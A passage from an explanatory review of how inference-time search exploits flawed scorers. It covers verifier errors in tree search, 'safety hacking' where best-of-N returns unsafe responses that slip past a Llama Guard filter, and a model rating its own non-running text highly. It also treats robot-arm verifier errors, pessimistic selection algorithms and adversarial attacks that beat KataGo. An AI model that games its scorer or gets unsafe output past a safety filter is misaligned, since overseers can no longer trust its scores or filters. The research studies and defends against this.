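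Yu and colleagues traced the failed searches that used the outcome value model. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several completions (4 or 16, depending on the problem set) reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches, there was a step where at least one candidate was valid but the search kept no valid ones. In the rest, the generating model had written no valid candidate at some step. This split probably slightly overstates the verifier's share of the failures, because a bad partial solution can reach the right answer by luck and count as valid.

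A misranking does this much damage only because beam search discards candidates permanently. Yu and colleagues kept the same verifier but had the search draw candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. The search then kept a valid candidate more often, by up to 2% on GSM8K and by 5–12% on the difficulty levels missing from the training data. They also tried completing each partial solution once and using the verifier's score for the completed version. This helped on every problem set, by up to 6%, so the verifier scored finished solutions more accurately than unfinished ones. Both tests measured single selection steps rather than final answers, so they show where the search loses good candidates but not how many more problems it would solve.

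Widening a beam search can also make newer and larger models less accurate. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as beams widened for non-reasoning models and for reasoning models that do best with short chains of reasoning. For long-reasoning models such as Qwen3-32B, accuracy levelled off or declined. The scorer, the search rule or both can cause such a decline.

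Part of the trouble is that the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces this finding to 1993 work on reinforcement learning. If eight partial solutions are equally good and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by 1.4 on average. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate once, from finished responses, so it amounts to a beam search one step deep. A deeper search picks again at every step, each time building on a candidate whose score is probably too high. Later work on tree search with learned value functions found that searching deeper could lead to worse decisions.

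### How accurate a scorer tree search needs

The gains from tree search on open-ended text are hard to check, and TreeBoN's advantage over best-of-128 rests on GPT-4's judgement.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, used tasks with known answers. A 13-billion-weight model, CodeLlama, wrote database queries for two collections of questions, Spider and Bird, and short programs for GSM8K problems. The researchers compared three ways of using a scorer:

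- Reranking scores a few finished programs and returns the best (a small best-of-n).
- Iterative correction has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds, guided by the score.
- Tree search extends the best partial program by one step at a time. It completes each new step in several ways and gives the step the highest score that any completion receives.

The researchers varied the scorer's accuracy by replacing the correct score s with 1 − s in a chosen share of cases. Reranking improved steadily as the scorer became more accurate. Tree search did worse than both other methods at 80% accuracy or below, improved sharply at 90%, and then overtook them.

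The scoring rule helps explain the threshold. If each step is scored five times independently and keeps the highest score, a 10% error rate per score gives a bad step at least one undeserved high score 41% of the time. With a 20% error rate, this rises to 67%. Tree search runs this risk at every step, while reranking runs it only once.

The 90% threshold comes from one program-writing model and three sets of problems, with simulated errors that are independent of one another. Real scorers tend to repeat a mistake whenever the same kind of wrong program appears, which could raise or lower the threshold.

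Chen and colleagues then tested real language models as scorers. Most fell well short of 90% accuracy when choosing between a correct and a wrong program, though GPT-4 Turbo reached 93.8% on GSM8K. Running the programs helped a lot. On Bird, giving a score of zero to every program that failed to run raised CodeLlama's accuracy as a scorer from 49.4% to 78.8%. With a version of CodeLlama that was trained as a scorer and was also given each query's results, accuracy on Spider was 70.3% for reranking and 67.5% for tree search, compared with 71.0% and 76.2% with a perfect scorer. Tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as reranking.

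One failure showed that a search can find an exploit without any training. In iterative correction on GSM8K, CodeLlama was told to fix a program but tended to write an explanation in English instead. These explanations couldn't run, but CodeLlama, which was also the scorer, rated them higher because they shared words with the problem. The score determined which text the model revised next, and this created a small feedback loop within a single answer. Only 10.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 39.7% for reranking with the same scorer. Rejecting text that wouldn't run raised the accuracy of iterative correction to 42.2%.

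Some failures of tree search had causes other than the scorer. Chen and colleagues examined 61 cases in which tree search failed but reranking with the strongest scorers they used gave a correct program. In 35 of them, the scorer rated a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, tree search stopped before it found a correct program. Better scores wouldn't necessarily have helped in those 26 cases. A longer search might have, but it would also have taken more time and given more wrong programs a chance to score well.

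Tree search can fail even with a perfect scorer. On Bird, the researchers studied 25 questions that tree search got wrong and iterative correction got right, although both used that scorer. In 12 of them, several partial programs had the same score and tree search continued the wrong one. Such ties happen easily early in a search, because nothing has worked yet and every step scores zero.

Work on a method called ReSCALE (2026) describes another faulty search rule. More AlphaZero-style search lowered accuracy until the researchers changed the rule for selecting actions. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a search has exploited its scorer. To show exploitation, researchers need to find responses that the scorer overrated, as Yu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did.

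### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Companies often want a response that is both safe and good, and they may have a separate model to judge each. A common method draws N responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, examine how the errors of the two models combine. They use "safety hacking" to mean returning an unsafe response that passes the filter.

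The filter's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe response that passes the filter and scores higher than any safe response could. A single such draw is enough to make the search return an unsafe response, so this happens at least 63% of the time for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500.

The unsafe responses needn't score higher on average. In Wachi and colleagues' toy example, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The safe responses that pass have a mean reward score of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the unsafe ones have a mean of about 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the unsafe scores vary more, about one in 12 exceeds 1.6, compared with about one in 32,000 of the safe scores. Among responses that pass and score above 1.6, unsafe ones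 are therefore about 65 times as common as safe ones. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe share of returned responses rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. When the researchers instead picked at random among responses that passed, the share stayed close to 2.3%.

They then tried real models. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, wrote 256 responses to each of 714 harmful or manipulative prompts. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, filtered the responses, and a separate classifier decided which were truly unsafe. The researchers ran the whole search once with each of two public reward models, Beaver and Skywork, using the same responses and filter decisions.

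| Reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | No safe response passed | An unsafe response outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

(The last two columns split the result for N = 256, and rounding leaves small gaps. All figures leave out cases where the filter rejected everything.)

This is a clean test of the scorer's role because only the reward model changed. More search made the returned responses less safe with one reward model and safer with the other. With Beaver, the proxy reward kept rising with N while a language-model judge's rating of safety and usefulness fell.

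Wachi and colleagues also tried a softer rule. It limits the range of the reward scores and draws a response at random, with a probability that rises only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a cutoff. With Beaver, this kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level. With Skywork, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at N = 256, against 6.8% for the ordinary search, because a rule that relies less on the scores benefits less when they are accurate. Neither rule fixes the filter, which lets some unsafe responses through. A random pick among the responses that pass is unsafe 9.1% of the time.

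The "true" label here comes from another classifier, which can also be wrong, and the prompts were chosen to provoke unsafe answers. The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is far smaller than the collapse in the toy example. The theory covers only independent draws. Wachi and colleagues suspect that tree search, which steers the writing towards high scores, could amplify a filter's mistakes more, but they didn't test this.

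### Robot arms and a flawed simulator

Researchers can directly observe whether a robot acts safely. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model controlled a simulated arm in 60 cases, such as handing over a can or placing a banana near obstacles or a person's hand. They ran each case ten times for every setting.

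At each decision, the model proposed N short movements, with N as high as 75. A physics simulator predicted the result of each movement over the next five control steps. Half of the verifier's score depended on avoiding predicted violations, such as touching the hand, and half on progress on the task. The arm then carried out the movement with the highest score.

The researchers added errors only to the verifier's predictions, not to the arm's actual environment. One error added noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, and two others made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. This let them rescore the chosen movement with an accurate simulator and see how much the verifier had overrated it.

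They also tested soft best-of-n, which picks a movement at random, with odds that grow exponentially with its score. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm finished the task without a violation, followed by the share with any violation.

| Verifier | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75, at one of the better settings |
|---|---|---|
| None (one movement, no search) | 43.8% / 10.3% | – |
| Accurate | 49.8% / 4.5% | – |
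| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% |

Searching with a flawed verifier was no worse overall than not searching, but it lost much of the accurate verifier's benefit, especially the drop in violations. Even the accurate verifier is a proxy, since it looks only five steps ahead, and half the runs with it still didn't end in safe completion.

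Soft selection improved both measures for every kind of error, but the evidence is modest. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so a four-point gap between two figures is only about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. The researchers also tried four degrees of softness on the same cases, and none was best in all of them. When selection was close to random, most of the gain from searching disappeared.

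The totals combine two kinds of unsafe movement. Some are chosen because the verifier predicts the violation but gives more weight to progress on the task, which could happen even if its predictions were perfect. Others are chosen because the verifier predicts no violation, and only in these cases does search exploit its errors. Khattar and colleagues counted the second kind in 40 of the cases. With the two errors in the arm's response, the count rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 as N grew. Yet over all 60 cases, violations were less common with 75 candidates than with one, because search avoided more violations that the verifier could predict than it added ones that the verifier missed.

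Discarding every movement with a predicted violation before choosing doesn't remove the unsafe movements that the predictions miss. When the researchers applied this stricter rule to saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that increase may be because the rule made more choices when it had more candidates. With 75 it always chose a movement, but with the first five it chose nothing at 268 decisions because none of them looked safe.

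In some groups of tasks the harm clearly outweighed the benefit. When the verifier overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% (41 of 50 runs) at N = 30 to 70% (35 of 50) at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, but in a repeat with 18 runs per case, safe completion also fell, from 77% to 64%. In a task with a frying pan and noisy positions, the verifier's score for the chosen movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20 as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75. The accurate score for the same movements stayed near zero, and the arm almost never completed the task, whereas it always did with the accurate verifier.

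Finally, Khattar and colleagues tried to correct the verifier by refitting the weights on safety and progress, using soft selection throughout. On the tasks near people, safe completion no longer declined but rose from 80% at N = 30 to 86% at N = 75. Elsewhere the new weights helped little or did harm. When the verifier underestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. With noisy positions, the refit gave the safety score zero weight, presumably because predictions off by 10 cm were little help in detecting contact, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

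## Search methods that hold back

The top score in a large sample is usually too high, just as the winning bid in an auction often is (economists call this the winner's curse). Several groups have therefore designed searches that still draw many responses but rely less on the top score. These searches return one of the base model's responses, so the np bound applies to them too. The groups hope their searches do better than the bound guarantees.

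The pasta question shows how their choices differ. Responses A, B and D come from the first section, E and F are new, and all the numbers are invented. The unfamiliarity column shows how much a response differs from those the scorer usually evaluates.

| | Response | Cook | Automatic scorer | Unfamiliarity | Chance under soft selection | Chance under proportional selection | Score minus unfamiliarity |
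|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "It boils cooler up there, so cook the pasta a few minutes longer." | 9 | 7 | 0.5 | 13% | 20% | 6.5 |
| B | The same advice, with a hedge in front | 8 | 5 | 0.5 | 5% | 0% | 4.5 |
| D | "Pasta comes in many shapes." | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| E | "Great question!" forty times | 0 | 10 | 6 | 59% | 50% | 4 |
| F | A table of boiling points and cooking times by altitude | 10 | 8 | 3 | 22% | 30% | 5 |

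Best-of-5 picks the highest-scoring response, E. Soft selection, the random rule from the robot experiments, multiplies a response's odds by about 1.65 for each extra point it scores. Proportional selection ignores responses that score below a cutoff, here 5, and picks each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Subtracting each response's unfamiliarity from its score and then picking the highest result gives A.

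Neither random rule does especially well here, since both return E more often than a uniformly random pick from the five would. Their advantage appears in large samples. Suppose 1,000 draws contain one response like E and about equal numbers of the other four. Best-of-1,000 always returns the response like E, while soft selection returns it 0.6% of the time and proportional selection 0.3%.

### Finding the peak

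In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study overoptimisation, which they call inference-time reward hacking. Their analysis covers any search with one adjustable setting, such as n, as long as increasing the setting raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence from the base model. The hacking threshold is the value of the setting above which the average true score is lower than at the threshold itself.

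The main theorem is that the average true score has at most one turning point as the setting increases. It applies to best-of-n and to other searches that shift probability towards higher-ranked responses in a similarly regular way. The average can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If that is right, tuning is easy, because an average that starts to fall after rising will not rise again.

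The theorem claims this for every bounded true score, which is too broad. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 10th and 20th percentiles or between the 90th and 95th, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then averages 0.150 at n = 1, 0.123 at n = 2, 0.259 at n = 13 and 0.072 at n = 50, so the average changes direction twice. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The claim does hold for best-of-n if the true score rises with proxy rank up to some point and falls after it. This is the usual picture of a scorer that works well except at the very top, so the theorem probably holds in the cases where people would want to use it.

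HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues built on this theorem, looks for the peak directly. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores and replaces each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the average true score at percentile u, best-of-n earns the average of r(u) weighted by n·uⁿ⁻¹. At the peak, the slope of this average with respect to n is zero:

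∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

HedgeTune solves this numerically and rounds n to a whole number. For example, if quality at rank u is r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, it rises until about the 95th percentile, then drops to zero at the top. Average quality with n draws is n/(n+1) − n/(n+100), which peaks at 0.82 when n = 10. The average is 0.49 with either 1 draw or 100.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). In this case n stays fixed and HedgeTune adjusts λ. At λ = 0 the pick is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The average true score peaks when proxy rank and true score have zero covariance among the responses the search returns. Raising λ helps as long as higher-ranked responses are still better on average, and hurts once they are worse.

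### A random number of draws

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues wanted a method with only one, so they introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the total as n. When it samples ten responses on average, the response it returns is at the 90th percentile on average, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

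The randomness lets Best-of-Poisson approximate the ideal RL solution, since sampling from that solution exactly would mean scoring every possible continuation of a text. If percentiles replace the raw scores, the approximation is very close, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher than the ideal solution's at the same average proxy score. The paper therefore describes the method as an answer-time approximation to RLHF. It lets developers try many strengths of optimisation without training a model for each.

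That description depends on the percentiles. Best-of-Poisson ignores the size of a scoring error, as best-of-n does, and can make a response at most μ + 1 times as likely. RL on raw scores has no such limit.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning on an artificial scorer. They had a small language model write 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, and defined the true score to equal the proxy score except at the top of the range, where the true score fell as the proxy score rose. When the two scores differed on only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection achieved a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

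They then trained small proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-n peaked and then declined, the tuned methods reached the peak without the later decline. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which amounts to not searching.

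All of this requires true scores, and a developer with plenty of them would hardly need the proxy. According to the paper, they are needed only once, for calibration, so a slow and expensive judge can supply them. That is reasonable, but the judge's mistakes then carry over to HedgeTune, as they do to experiments with a gold model, and a small calibration sample can still miss rare exploits.

### A penalty that grows with coverage

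InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose in place of best-of-n, has separate settings for the number of draws, N, and for distrust of the scorer, β. It is the proportional selection of the pasta table, where β = 2:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff t at which the average of max(0, score − t)/β over the sample equals 1. For the five pasta responses, t = 5.
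3. Give each response the weight max(0, score − t)/β. A gets 1, F gets 1.5, E gets 2.5 and the others get 0.
4. Go through a batch of N draws in order and accept each with probability weight/M, where M is the weight that the highest possible score would earn (2.5 if scores stop at 10). The theory uses a fresh batch, while the experiments reused the first one to save computation.
5. Return the first accepted response. If the search accepts none, return one more ordinary draw.

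The weights maximise the average proxy score minus β times the χ² divergence. This divergence equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the search's own coverage coefficient. The scorer's average error on the returned responses is at most √(C·ε²), so penalising C directly limits that error.

Limiting KL divergence restrains rare exploits less than proportional selection does. Suppose a glitch gives E a score of 30 instead of 10 in the sample of 1,000. Soft selection, which approximates the KL solution, now returns E 99% of the time, while proportional selection returns it 1.3% of the time.

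Adding draws doesn't make the search greedier. For a fixed β the algorithm aims at one fixed distribution, and a larger N only brings it closer. Once N exceeds roughly R/β times a logarithmic factor, where R is the range of the scores, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants,

regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

In this formula, C is a property of the comparator. The β·C term is the loss from holding back, and the ε²/β term is the loss from relying on the scorer. Setting β = ε/√C makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound for any method. Achieving this requires a number of draws that grows like 1/ε, somewhat more than the ε^(−2/3) of a well-tuned best-of-n.

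The algorithm is described as "scaling-monotonic", but a footnote narrows the term. Performance can still fall as N grows if it started above the guaranteed level, though it can't fall below that level. The guarantee can also be empty. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it limits regret to some constant times 1, and regret on that scale can't exceed 1 anyway.

In the illustration with one exploit in 1,000, the protection comes with a lower peak score. With unlimited draws and the best β, proportional selection reaches an average true score of about 0.9 and returns an exploit about 5% of the time. Best-of-n reaches 1.3 at its peak but falls to −2.3 at n = 1,000. If developers also clip the proxy scores at 4, proportional selection reaches about 1.3 as well.

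The measured results follow the same pattern. Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with their algorithm at its best β. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy on GSM8K relative to a single draw, using the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

| Base model | Smallest: best-of-8,192 | Smallest: pessimism | Largest: best-of-8,192 | Largest: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
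| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a small gain for every model with the weak scorer, but it gained less than best-of-n for every model with the strong scorer, with a clear gap for Mistral-7B. The comparison slightly favors the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β but left best-of-n at a large fixed number of draws. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well as their method, as their theory predicts for answers that are either right or wrong. They expect their method to have a larger advantage on graded tasks such as judging whole proofs.

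So the algorithm is mainly a protection against an unreliable scorer. It is worth using when nobody knows how reliable the scorer is on a given prompt, but it loses some performance when the scorer is good. The softer rule that Wachi and colleagues tried behind a safety filter has the same proportional form, and it behaved the same way with their two reward models.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

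Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the χ² penalty is too conservative because it holds the search back from all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model's scores for them are wrong. Their alternative, caution, penalizes each response according to an estimate of how unfamiliar it is to the reward model. Block also co-authored InferenceTimePessimism.

The idea reverses a trick from reinforcement learning called curiosity. To make a game-playing program explore, researchers reward it for reaching situations that a second network predicts badly, since bad predictions suggest that the situation is new. Caution treats the same prediction error as a warning:

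1. Pick a layer inside the reward model. For any response, this layer computes a list of numbers on the way to the final score.
2. Let the base model answer a set of training questions, and train a small second network to predict those numbers from the question and answer. Nobody has to label the answers as right or wrong.
3. At answer time, compute the squared distance between the predicted and actual numbers. A large distance means that the response is unlike those in step 2.
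4. Put scores and distances on a common scale, subtract λ times the distance from the score, and return the response with the highest result.

The extra computation is modest, about as much again as scoring the response.

The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion weights and the same small reward model that had lowered accuracy in the table above. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K training questions, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder competition problems (MATH-500) and BigBench-Hard, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

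| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution beats even a perfectly tuned best-of-n, which InferenceTimePessimism rarely did. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is generous, though, because it is a relative figure and compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the relative gain is 13.4%. The paper also describes caution's accuracy as rising monotonically with N, but its table shows a 1.5-point drop from the peak.

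In the other two columns, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar-looking response worked best. On BigBench-Hard the reward model was so misleading that 512 draws brought accuracy down to 1.7%. Yu, Wu and Block rightly read this as evidence that caution helps against a failing scorer, but the combined method still lost 7.5 points there because it still used that scorer. A user would need to know how bad the scorer is before choosing λ, which HedgeTune also requires. On GSM8K at least, λ didn't need to be set precisely, and the penalty did best with 60–80% of the total weight.

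Two further tests help explain when the method works. The penalty helped much less when the target was a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's own layer, with accuracy at N = 512 reaching 74.9% at best, against 81.0% with the reward model's features. In the other test, full-size predictors had about half the prediction error of the lightweight ones, but their accuracy peaked at only about 80%, compared with 82–83% for most of the lightweight ones. The full-size predictors had also become good at predicting unfamiliar responses, so their prediction error was a weaker sign that a response was unfamiliar.

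One example in the paper suggests that some of the gain may come from ranking badly formatted answers lower. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem first among 1,000 candidates, and caution moved it to 996th. The solution also didn't end with the answer in the required format. The solution that caution ranked highest, for another problem, was short, correct and in the right format. If many of the overrated solutions broke the format, a few lines of code could have rejected them.

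The supporting theorem assumes a simplified setting in which responses are points in space, the true score depends on only a few directions, and the scorer is exactly right in those directions but may be wrong in all the others. Under further conditions on the predictor, caution's advantage over best-of-n grows at least as fast as √(log N), and its shortfall from the best response drawn becomes negligible in relative terms. The theorem gives precise conditions under which the method should work, but it assumes that every scoring error lies in an unfamiliar direction.

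### Other candidates and other scorers as a check

Jinnai and colleagues (2024) add a minimum-Bayes-risk term to best-of-n, which compares candidates with one another and favours those close to the rest of the sample over outliers. According to Yu, Wu and Block, this improved on best-of-n as N grew, but the number of pairs to compare rises with the square of N, reaching about 131,000 for 512 candidates. Reward-model ensembles score each response with several models and use, for instance, the average or lowest score. If three models each overrate a given kind of response 1% of the time, independently, all three do so once in a million. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles also require several reward models, and many developers train only one.

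### What holding back costs

All these methods reject some good responses because they are unusual. In the pasta table, the cautious choice is A, although the cook liked F best. The loss is small there but grows as tasks get harder. On a hard problem, the base model may write the correct solution only once in 1,000 tries, using an approach unlike anything the scorer or the predictor was trained on. Without other evidence of quality, a rule that avoids rare, high-scoring outliers can't distinguish this solution from an exploit.

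These methods don't catch errors that look ordinary. Suppose the base model answers the pasta question with the flattering response C instead of D. The scorer gives C a 9, and its unfamiliarity is perhaps 0.5, because the base model writes such responses 5% of the time and the predictor was trained on the base model's responses. Caution discards the forty greetings and returns C with an adjusted score of 8.5, compared with 6.5 for A. Proportional selection returns C 30% of the time. An ensemble helps only if some of its members were trained on ratings from people who didn't favor responses that agreed with them. HedgeTune, given a judge who knows the physics, would recommend fewer draws, but even a single draw returns C 5% of the time.

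## Go programs: does deeper search protect a flawed evaluator?

Choosing more cautiously among candidates can help with a flawed scorer. Searching deeper might also help, because looking further ahead could expose the scorer's mistakes before anyone acts on them. Go programs are a good test of this because they search with a learned evaluator and every finished game has a definite winner.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Most of these experiments used KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself.

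### What search adds to the network

KataGo's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, one new position (a "visit") at a time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule for choosing where to look. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

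V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimate over all positions searched from move c onward, and π(c) is the probability that the network gives the move. S is the number of positions searched from the current one onward, S(c) is the number searched from c onward, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest result, so it looks for the replies that are worst for KataGo.

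When a line of play reaches the end of a game, the actual result replaces the network's estimate. The bonus for a neglected move keeps growing, so an unlimited search would eventually try everything and play perfectly, however bad the network was. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a real search stops far short of most endings, and V(c) consists almost entirely of the network's estimates. Averaging these estimates cancels errors that vary between positions, but not an error they all share.

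Suppose the network misses a danger so completely that V is the same for every move. The formula then spreads visits roughly in proportion to π. If the danger depends on two moves by the opponent, each with a probability of 1%, and KataGo's replies are forced, about one visit in 10,000 follows the line to its end. If it depends on four such moves, only about one in 100 million does, so a search of 10 million visits would probably never reach the end of that line.

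### Two attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

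The first adversary took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo. It secured one corner, left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo's network then usually passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained on, the scattered stones stopped most of that area from counting, so KataGo lost. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%.

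The researchers then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing too early and trained a second adversary. This took more compute than the first, about 14% of what was used to train KataGo, though a later estimate is 10%. The second adversary won by a different method, the cyclic attack. KataGo builds a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

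| KataGo's visits per move | Passing attack wins | Cyclic attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 15% | – |
| 32 | about 0% | – |
| 4,096 | – | 97% |
| 1 million | – | 82% |
| 10 million | – | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

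The adversaries are poor Go players, and a novice on the research team beat both. But a Go expert on the team learned the cyclic attack from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo-based bot on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

### Why search fixed one flaw and not the other

A premature pass can lose the game on the next move, because if the opponent also passes, the game ends and the rules determine the exact score. A search of a few dozen visits will usually include the opponent's pass, and the exact score then counts against the network's mistaken estimate.

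However, the passing adversary trained only against KataGo without search, while the cyclic adversary eventually trained against KataGo with 131,072 visits. When the researchers let the passing adversary simulate KataGo's search exactly, its win rate against 8 visits rose from 15% to 88%, but it won only 8% of games against 16 visits. An adversary trained against deeper search might have found a version of the trick that held up better.

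In the cyclic attack, KataGo's last chance to save the ring comes several moves before the ring is captured, and the network misjudges the positions in between. Wang and colleagues measured this delay in 50 games that KataGo lost, 25 at each of two search settings. It averaged 6.4 moves with modest search and 8.4 with 10 million visits. If each turn offers ten plausible moves, those two extra moves multiply the number of continuations by 100.

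More search corrected many of KataGo's mistakes. The falling win rates alone don't prove this, since with more search KataGo might build fewer rings or play moves the adversary predicts less well. The researchers therefore took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits and had it search them again. It chose a winning move in two positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

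Those ten positions came from an older adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. KataGo did much worse in positions from the fully trained adversary. In five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, the researchers returned to the last position it could still have won and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move every time. The samples are small, but they suggest that deeper search mostly corrects mistakes when the adversary hasn't learned to set traps too deep for it to find.

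### Repairing the network instead

If search can't make up for the network's blind spot, developers can try to remove it through training. In December 2022 KataGo's developer began to start some of its practice games from cyclic positions, at first 0.08% of them and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

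Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, an adversary trained against the latest KataGo, and KataGo then played 18% of its training games against that adversary. The second was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

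| Defended program | Attack | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the adversary from the final round | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
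| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. Ordinary amateurs can avoid this mistake and the cyclic ones almost every time.

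The defences increased the compute needed for an attack. Training the adversary that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 GPU-days, including the training of the earlier adversaries it started from, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. But the compute used to train KataGo had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the attacker's compute relative to KataGo's hardly changed. The nine-round defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, and the undefended version won 66% of their games when both used the same amount of search.

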